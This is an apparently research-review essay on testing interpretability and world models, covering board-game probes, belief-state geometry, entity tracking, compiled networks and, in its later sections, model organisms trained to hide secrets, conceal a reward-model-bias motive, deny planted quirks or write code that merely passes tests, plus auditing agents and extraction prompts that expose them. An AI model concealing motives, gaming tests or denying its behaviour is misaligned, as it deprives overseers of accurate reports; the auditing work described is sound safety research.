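Probes test for properties that a researcher chose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features, and nobody has a list of the features it should find in ordinary text. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how few features were active at a time and how well those features reproduced the model's activations. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to get a list of features to expect. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two similar models, one for Othello and one for chess, and checked the features against statements like "there is a knight on f3".

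They used two scores based on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector raises few false alarms and misses few cases. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each statement and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they kept every feature that was right at least 95% of the time about some statement, used them together to fill in the boards of new games, and scored the result.

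| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best SAEs recovered most of the board, though usually not with one feature per piece and square. They also missed information that linear probes could read from the same activations. SAEs with 8,192 features recovered the board better than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes scored equally well on the older measures.

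The researchers again wrote the list of statements, so a feature for something they hadn't thought of gets no credit. The coding of the board also mattered here, because many features were relative to the player about to move. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this complication by using only the activations just before white's moves.

### Legal moves from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a program can predict legal moves without knowing the game. Li and colleagues had taken such predictions as a first sign that a model does know it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. Any column with space left is a legal move, so a program that ignores the game and names a column at random will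 be right in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, every legal continuation of one is also legal after the other. Their compression test samples 30 of the model's continuations of the first sequence and checks whether the model gives every step a probability above 1% when they follow the second. The pair fails if any continuation does not meet this threshold. A companion test checks whether the model distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.

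Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state consists of the current intersection and the destination. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But the street map they reconstructed from the routes of a model trained on random walks contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They also applied the tests to the two Othello models of Li and colleagues. The table combines results from both studies. The probe accuracies are for linear probes on the taxi models and for the best non-linear probes on the Othello models.

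| Model | Legal top prediction | Probe accuracy | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% |
| Taxi, random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 98% |

The failures in the last column are hard to predict from the probe accuracies, and they had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The Othello model trained on championship games failed in much the same way, while the one trained on random games kept making legal moves.

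The championship model's score of zero may be somewhat harsh. The model learned which moves strong players choose, and the order of earlier moves may carry information about the players, so predicting different moves for the same board could be reasonable. This wouldn't justify the illegal moves it made after small disturbances, though.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what such models use when they learn something new. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formula they recovered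 was nonsense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. For one sample it was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance.

Othello models also made poor use of the board on new tasks. They tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but kept the set of legal moves correct, which is all that predicting moves requires. This result is compatible with the accurate probes of Nanda and colleagues, because a probe measures what someone can extract from the activations, while this experiment measured what the model relies on when it learns a new task.

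### Illegal moves from a correct board

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on either random games or games played by people and chess engines. They then tested the models against opponents that always moved legally but tried to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

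None of the models was sound, which would require choosing a legal move after every legal sequence. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data moved legally at least 99.75% of the time. But the opponent got the standard model trained on 10 million random games to choose an illegal move in 97% of attempts. Training on random games had produced a coherent model of Othello, but it didn't guarantee one of chess. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust and failed in about 38% of attempts, though it failed in 86% when the games started with 60 random moves.

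Balogh and Jelasity also examined the board that a linear probe read from each model. An opponent that tried to make this board inaccurate provoked fewer illegal moves than the one that looked ahead. Only 19% of the illegal moves it provoked from the model trained on human games would have been legal on the probe's board, so the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule out the move. Training models to report the board as well as the next move hardly helped either. They conclude that in most of their models the board read by the probe has little causal influence on the move.

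The apparent conflict between the chess result and the successful edits in Othello may come from the choice of layer. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, where a model may already have finished using it, while Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their edits in the middle of the network. The chess result shows again that an accurate probe can't establish what caused a move.

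*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that poor behaviour alone doesn't prove that a model lacks a robust world model. To show that, researchers would also have to examine the model's internals or explain why their test brings out everything the model can do. The chess models partly support this argument, because they made illegal moves even though a nearly correct board could be read from their activations. Whether a board that the model fails to use should count as a world model is partly a matter of definition. The illegal moves matter more than the readable board to someone who wants to know whether the model will play legally.

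The same ambiguity affects tests that use behaviour alone. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five leading AI models of the time explore small grid worlds freely, then asked them to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice a change in the rules or plan a route to a goal. People did substantially better, which Warrier and colleagues attribute to differences in how people and models explored and revised their beliefs. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model failed to form a good representation or failed to use it.

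### When the text does not settle the state

In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the board. An ideal reader of the transcript would be certain about every square, so the model's representation of the board should match the recorded state. This no longer holds when the text reveals only part of the state.

Suppose the key is always in either the drawer or Ana's bag. Every minute, somebody moves it to the other place with probability 0.1. Ana then shakes her bag. It jingles with probability 0.8 if the key is inside and, because the bag also contains coins, 0.2 if it isn't. The text records only "jingle" or "silence". Researchers call this a hidden Markov process because the next state depends only on the current one, and the reader sees signals instead of states.

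After some minutes of text, an ideal reader gives the bag a probability of 0.3. Before the next shake, the key may have moved, so the probability becomes

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

The next word is "jingle". By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

$$P(\text{bag} \mid \text{jingle}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.34}{0.8 \times 0.34 + 0.2 \times 0.66} \approx 0.67.$$

After "silence", the probability would have been about 0.11. The reader also needs nothing from the past except 0.67 to predict the next word. With another possible move taken into account, the probability of the bag is 0.64, so the probability of "jingle" is about 0.58.

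The simulator's record might still have the key in the drawer. A probe that returns "bag" would then count as wrong, although no reader of the text could have done better. Scoring by the most probable place also hides the difference between a model that gives the bag 0.67 and one that gives it 0.99, and the second would predict the next word badly. The right target is the whole distribution, 0.67 for the bag and 0.33 for the drawer. The simulator can supply it because it stores the probabilities that generated the text.

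Shai and colleagues (2024) used this kind of target in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Their main example was Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A distribution over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and for Mess3 the points that an ideal reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its final activations to the ideal distributions. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations.

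Later work examined how a transformer arrives at these distributions. Bayes' rule updates the previous result one token at a time, but a transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel within each layer. Cao and colleagues summarize this work as showing that the model adds up small corrections from each earlier token. They also report that transformers trained on a limited set of Markov chains can infer the transition probabilities of an unfamiliar chain from the text they are given.

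Of the targets in these experiments, the ideal distribution is closest to the model's belief, because it describes what a perfect reader would conclude from the same text. But a model that has learned the wrong jingle rate will have a different belief, and a probe that reports that belief correctly will score worse against this target.

### From board games to open text

Some of the findings extend to larger language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards for the matching. The models had been built for ordinary language, but they were still tested on Othello games. Researchers who train probes on ordinary text can also use random networks and control labels, provided they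 have labels to train the probes on.

Nanda and colleagues could tell that "mine" and "yours" was a better coding than "black" and "white" because they could score both against the same recorded boards. That discovery would be much harder to repeat on open text, where no such record exists. A linear probe's failure there is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent something, such as a user's intentions, because the model may represent it in categories that nobody has tried.

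Edits also provide much weaker evidence outside games and simulators. In Othello, the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal after a disc changes colour. If a researcher edits a chatbot's apparent belief about where a user's key is, some changes in the answer are predictable, but no rule determines everything that should change or stay the same. Jin and Rinard's comparison requires knowing what the text would have been in a world with different rules, and they concede that this could be hard to work out, especially outside synthetic settings. Nobody knows the probabilities that generate ordinary conversation either, so there is no ideal distribution to compare with a model's activations.

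It is also hard to predict how coherent a language model's picture of the world will be. Training on random games produced a coherent Othello model but unsound chess models, and the taxi models differed depending on the kind of route they learned from. To study how models handle ordinary sentences while keeping a record of the true state, researchers have to invent the state first and then write text based on it.

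## Texts written from an invented state of affairs

Researchers who generate a text from a table of facts also know everything that follows from the table, including facts that no sentence states. For example, if the key was the only thing in the drawer, the drawer is empty after Ana takes the key out. With invented worlds like this, researchers can use ordinary sentences to test models that learned from ordinary text.

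### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed the language models BART and T5 on texts about two invented worlds. In Alchemy, people had written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in a row of beakers, and the data recorded what each beaker held after every instruction. Li, Nye and Andreas added a description of the starting contents before the instructions, so a careful reader can work out every later state. The second world came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. The game engine supplies the facts, but a player who hasn't looked everywhere can't know all of them, so each statement about this world is true, false or unknown.

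To test a statement such as "the chest is open", the researchers ran it through the language model and averaged the model's activations. They also averaged the activations at the words in the story that mention the chest. A simple classifier then compared the two averages and returned a label.

The table gives the share of beakers or objects for which every statement was correct, and the share of whole states with no errors.

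| Method | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The probe scored 75.5% for beakers, only 12.8 points above the 62.7% obtained by assuming nobody touched them. The gap between the probe and the guesses is much clearer in the whole-state scores, but the probe recovered only one Alchemy state in seven. Most of what it recovered came from T5's original training on ordinary text, since the probe still scored 74.1% for beakers when T5 had no further training on Alchemy.

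In Alchemy, a probe could read a beaker's final contents from the model's representations of the words that described its starting contents. This is possible because in BART and T5, the representation of each input word can depend on the words after it, which isn't true of most chatbots' models. In TextWorld, the location of the information was much less clear. With T5, a probe for the chest worked almost as well when it read mentions of another randomly chosen object (93.2%) as when it read mentions of the chest (94.6%).

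Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the represented state. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one that ended by emptying the first beaker and one that ended by emptying the second. They then replaced the first text's activations at the second beaker's description with those from the second text. No actual text had produced this mixture, but it should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was possible with both beakers empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed texts. The representation evidently influences what the model writes, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model's mistakes come from mistakes in that representation.

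Tests that used models' predictions instead of a probe gave less favourable results. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) concludes from such tests that models either do not capture the state of the world or do not use it.

### What is in Box 1?

Tang and colleagues used the seven boxes to find out when a model computes the state. In one text, a peach starts in Box 1, then someone adds a watch and moves an apple there from Box 0. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the three objects.

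There were 100 possible objects, and each set of probes had one classifier per object. All of them read the activation at the final "the":

- **Global probes** answer which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
- **Local probes** answer whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- **Mention probes** answer whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

If the model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads, the global probes should succeed. If it gathers only what the question requires, the local probes should succeed and the global probes should fail. The mention probes check that a failure of the global probes isn't due to a general lack of information about the objects, and they did well. In both CodeLlama-13B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the local probes succeeded and the global probes failed.

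After it reaches the question, the model might still work through the changes to Box 1 in order, with each layer applying the next change. If so, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in early layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues instead found that the earlier contents were readable in about the same layers as the final contents, only less accurately. One would expect this result if the model combines all the changes in parallel, since the earlier and final lists of objects largely overlap.

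They also looked for partial records in the middle of the text, at the box number in each instruction. Probes there reached 88% accuracy on CodeLlama-13B, close to the 89% that local probes reached at the final "the". But only 13% of the objects that the mid-text probes placed in a box were really there, compared with 57% at the final "the". The accuracy figures are close despite this difference because most objects are not in any given box. The example text mentions nine objects, and only the television is in Box 3, so a probe that always answered "not there" for Box 3 would be right about eight of the nine, or 89%.

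Both models did poorly on the version of the task that the researchers used for probing. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box less than 30% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did much worse than it did with two examples. A more capable model, or one of these models with a better prompt, might keep a running record after all.

Some of the evidence for the tag that suppresses removed objects came from the models' answers. After an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, the models became less likely to answer "jar" relative to the other objects, even when asked about another box. A probe could detect this removal at both the word "jar" and the number "2". When Tang and colleagues erased this information at "jar", the model listed the jar again, but erasing it at "2" made no difference. The suppression therefore depends on the tag on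 the object, whichever box the instruction named.

In the standard texts this shortcut never causes an error, because there is only one object of each kind. Once somebody removes the jar from Box 2, no jar is left. Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which the shortcut should cause errors, and asked the models about a box that still held the object. The table shows how often the models treated the object as gone.

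| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is told to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and somebody removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Somebody removes a peach from one box and then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases. It worked less often for the peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. The explanation predicted errors that earlier tests had missed, which is good evidence for it. Checking those predictions required knowing the true contents of the boxes, but not the true state of the model's internals.

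### Who lives in Peru?

Training a separate probe for every possible fact soon becomes impractical. With 60 names and 16 countries, there are already 960 possible statements about who lives where. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoid this by reading the words and their pairing separately. For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", their method works as follows:

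1. One probe for each category (names, countries, foods and occupations) checks the activation at every word and returns a value such as "Peru", or nothing.
2. A similarity score compares each country, food or occupation with each name.
3. A short algorithm pairs each of them with the name that has the highest score, and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The similarity score builds on an earlier finding that these activations are roughly the sum of two vectors:

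$$Z_{\text{Bob}} \approx f(\text{Bob}) + b_2$$

The vector $f(\text{Bob})$ represents the name, and the binding vector $b_2$ works like a label for "second person in the text". The activation at "Peru" contains a matching label. A useful score has to depend on the labels, not the words.

To find the directions that carry the labels, Feng and colleagues moved the labels of both people to their midpoint, and did the same for both countries. The model then matched people to countries at chance, giving the right country a probability of about 0.5. Let $F(x, y)$ be this probability after a small change $x$ to a name's activation and $y$ to a country's activation. The researchers used the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla_x \nabla_y F$ to calculate which changes would together raise the probability. Exchanging two people's activations along only the 50 most important of the 5,120 directions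 was enough to exchange their countries in the model's answers.

They trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, with six facts per text. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the facts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. The model under study was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. In the table, "overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions in the true and decoded sets combined.

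| Text | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

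On normal stories, asking the model works better than using the probes. The probes help when the model's answers don't match the text, as in the last two rows. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text correctly but still answer incorrectly.

The scores alone do not establish this, because the labels describe the text and not the model's belief. A text-only baseline would probably recover the facts too. Swapping the countries gives better evidence that the model uses what the probes read, but Feng and colleagues did that experiment on normal prompts. The result is perhaps least surprising when the model is told to answer the opposite, since it presumably has to work out the right answer to avoid it.

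Their test of gender bias is more revealing. The texts stated the occupation and gender of two people, for example a male nurse and a female CEO, and the researchers checked which gender the model paired with each occupation. Both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate when the text contradicted a stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. The bias therefore seems to affect how the model pairs genders with occupations internally, as well as how it answers. If the probe pairs "CEO" with "male" in this example, it may be correctly detecting a pairing the model made, even though the CEO in the text is female.

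The method works less well on more complicated texts. With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then said where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" lives, the probes got everything right only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random pairing. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another set of directions for such pairings, which stayed stable when researchers left out or reordered facts about the second and third entities.

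### Worlds where memory does not help

The flowerpot version of the key story and the texts about a female CEO both conflict with common knowledge, so that a model can't answer correctly from memory. A stricter method replaces the words with symbols that the model can't have seen before.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) describes a test of this kind, which he ran on the ChatGPT of 2023. A player faces ten boxes and ten keys, and at each step opens one box and takes one key. After some steps, the model has to say whether each box is open and whether the player has each key, 20 facts in all. In one version, the instructions define random strings for everything, so that `NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True` means that a certain box is open. Every test text gets new strings. Another version reverses the truth values, so that "True" means a box has not been opened.

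| Version (with five worked examples) | All 20 facts right | Single facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 36% | 95% |
| Random strings | 52% | 96% |
| Ordinary words, reversed truth values | 2% | 79% |
| Random strings, reversed truth values | 12% | 89% |

The scores for single facts are much less impressive than they look, because each step changes only two of the 20 facts. A model that copied the previous list and ignored the latest step would still get 90% right. Some correct answers were also accidental. Each fact has only two possible values, so a model that has recorded one wrongly can correct it by making another unprompted change. Yang found that this happened more often at later steps.

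He also checked whether long texts were hard because they had more steps or because their final state was more complicated. When he skipped the early steps and started from the state they would have produced, the share of perfect lists rose from 22% to 46% in the version with ordinary words and two worked examples. The number of updates was therefore a large part of the problem. The scores have little bearing on current models, but the controls would work just as well on them.

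### Quizzes after a text adventure

AI agents collect their own information, so what they should know depends on where they have been. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 30 TextWorld environments with 224 tasks that lead an agent through as many rooms and objects as possible. The agent then answers questions (1,967 in total) about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether things are locked or open. The game engine supplies the correct answers. A question counts as unanswerable for an agent that never had a chance to see the relevant evidence, for example because it never entered the kitchen.

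| Agent (with its full history in the prompt) | Tasks completed | Quiz answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% |

The agent that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score hardly changed. Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of what an agent knows about its environment. Add-on memory systems did not reliably help, possibly because their summaries lose details.

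The ranking needs some caution, however, because each agent has its own answer key. Qwen3-32B completed few tasks and so probably saw less, which may have left it with more questions where the right answer was that it couldn't know. Most of the agents scored lowest on locked or open objects, and Liu, Yuan and colleagues blame a lack of exploration. But the scoring is supposed to allow for what an agent never saw, so some of these errors may come from agents that guessed when they should have admitted they had no evidence. The broader conclusion is still plausible, since an agent can find the right chest without remembering which doors it passed.

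### How invented worlds can mislead

Template sentences can reveal the answer. In the original box texts, a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the apple" came before a question that began with the same words, so a model could answer by copying what followed them earlier. Tang and colleagues changed the first sentence to "The apple is in Box 1" to prevent this. The texts also had only one object of each kind, a less obvious clue that they noticed only after studying how the model handles removal. Other such regularities may well remain in texts that nobody has examined so closely.

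More natural text makes copying harder, but it also makes the true state less certain. When GPT-3.5 turns six facts into a story, it may drop or change one, so that the list of facts no longer matches the text. When asked, Tulu-2-13B recovered all six facts from 93% of the English stories, so most of the stories must have kept them intact. It recovered all six from only 40% of the Spanish versions, and we can't tell from this how much the translation lost and how much the model misunderstood.

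The list of possible facts also limits what a probe can find. Feng and colleagues have one relation per category, so any country next to a person's name is treated as the place where that person lives. From "Carol hates Italy", the method would presumably produce LivesIn(Carol, Italy). "Carol moved from Italy to Peru" would give her two countries of residence, because the algorithm can't replace an old fact with a new one. They mention changes of state as a subject for future work. If the model represents that Carol is homesick, no probe in the set can detect it.

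An unusual invented world may also change how a model processes a text. Yang suggests that random strings sometimes helped ChatGPT because they made it rely less on habits learned in training. But each version had only 50 texts, so the gap between 36% and 52% is just eight texts. A model that fails when truth values are reversed may have tracked the boxes correctly and then used "True" in its usual sense. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models didn't keep a running record because the texts name every object outright. Texts that refer to objects less directly might require one.

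Finally, these worlds contain almost no ambiguity. TextWorld's label "unknown" covers facts that the player hasn't discovered yet, but not facts that are merely likely or claims by a narrator who may be joking or mistaken. The chatbot user with the missing key has described at least two possible situations, one of which may be more likely. A probe for the location of objects in boxes can only output one box or none, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model represents both possibilities.

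## Models built to contain a known answer

When researchers test a model with an invented world, they know what is true in the story but not how the model represents it. Some therefore build the known answer into the model. They either construct a network to perform a computation they have chosen, or train a language model to have a particular secret or habit and check whether an investigator can find it.

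### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at every position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. At each position, the compiled network's activations consist of 14 numbers, 12 of which hold the input. One layer sets the 13th to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere. The next layer averages that number over all positions so far and stores the result in the 14th. Because the network's workings are fully known, an interpretability method that gives a different account of them is wrong.

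In a compiled network, most weights and activations are zero and every variable has its own dimensions, while trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. A method might therefore do well on compiled networks only because of their simpler structure. To address this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 networks for *InterpBench* to carry out circuits chosen in advance, and nearly all of those circuits came from compiled programs.

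Each network was trained with interchange interventions, which replace some of its activations with those from a different input. Training penalized the network if a swap in it and the matching swap in the program led to different outputs. With this penalty alone, components outside the intended circuit could still affect the output, so training also swapped activations in those components and penalized any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network, though each network performs only one small task and has too few features for them to overlap.

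When researchers train a benchmark network in the ordinary way, they can't be sure which algorithm it has learned. They can instead force an algorithm on it, but ordinary training might never produce anything similar.

### Models that keep a word secret

Nobody can specify the whole computation of a large language model, but researchers can train a model to have one known hidden behaviour. They call this a model organism and use it to test auditing methods. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, to play the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the secret word, so each copy had to infer its word to give new hints.

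The researchers made ten attempts on each model with each method. The table shows how often at least one attempt produced the word. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the network's last step, which turns activations into predictions of the next token.

| Method | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
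| Making the model continue a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Another language model that reads the hints | 95% |

The text-only baseline in the last row beat every tool that read activations. Cywiński and colleagues attach little weight to this result because a model with a hidden aim would not give hints about its aim. That is reasonable, but it also means that we can learn little about such models from success at Taboo.

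*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two harder cases. One model answers questions as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. The other follows an encoded instruction that it refuses to reveal. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret. It was right more than 90% of the time when it could read how the target model continued a sentence such as "My secret is". Information from the target's activations also helped, but less. The same information from the original model, which hadn't been trained on the secret, mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the secret rather than the auditor's general knowledge.

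Almost nothing worked when the auditor's material came from direct questions about the Taboo word. An earlier draft of the study had reported much better results from activations. The Taboo models in that draft were trained only on the game, and Cywiński and colleagues concluded that this made the activations unrealistically easy to read. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

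### An auditing game with a hidden motive

In an auditing game, investigators get a model and a set of tools, and must work out what someone trained into it. A widely used target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly from Oxford, on the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The fictional paper lists 52 biases, such as scoring recipes with chocolate higher and advice to see a doctor lower. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

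Three of four human teams found the hidden motive in the first version of the game (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). But people can't play again after learning the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents as investigators, which they can run repeatedly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such an agent different combinations of tools. These included a sparse autoencoder, a search engine for the target's training data, and a natural language autoencoder, which consists of a verbalizer and a second model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's sentences. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list odd habits.

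Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the verbalizer over the answer and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the habits, and it did not reliably help in any combination. When agents could search only the data from the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder did not help.

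The result is impressive because earlier successes by agents had depended on the training data. But the win rate is still low, and the choice of layer probably helped. Earlier research on the same model had located the idea of reward-model bias just before the middle layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders there. When they trained one at a later layer, its sentences described individual habits but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

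The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its initial weights already reflected the documents, although its own training data contained nothing about the fake paper. When it names the Oxford study, the name may come partly from those weights rather than from the activation it is reading. While this hardly affects an auditor who only wants to find the motive, it matters a good deal if the verbalizer's sentence is used as evidence of what the target represented at that moment.

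### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool that works on one organism may not work on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, like constant flattery, while others appear only in certain contexts, like a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. The researchers instilled it with either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To prevent admissions, they trained half the models on evasive answers alone and the other half on evasive answers together with examples of admissions to avoid.

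The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target and uses whatever extra tool it has been given. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each target and tool. The uplift is the difference from the success rate with chat alone:

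$$\text{uplift} = \text{success with chat and the tool} - \text{success with chat alone}$$

| Tool | Success | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% | |
| Many raw texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's messages, written by a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Many openings for the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
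| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

None of the three best tools reads activations, and all three depend heavily on the helper model, since the same techniques gave no improvement when the investigator had to write the inputs itself. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the stronger training they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

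A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that writes code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the sparse autoencoder found a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. Better investigators may close some of the gap, because the agents used Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model.

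The scoring doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so it doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. It may also be too harsh, because Llama had quirks before the additional training, and an agent that correctly reports one of those gets no credit.

### Why planted secrets are easy to read

Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on texts that all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves the subject readable even where nothing in the text calls for it. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the two middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

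$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts and $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$. The texts are random, so their content should largely cancel out, leaving whatever the fine-tuned model adds to every text.

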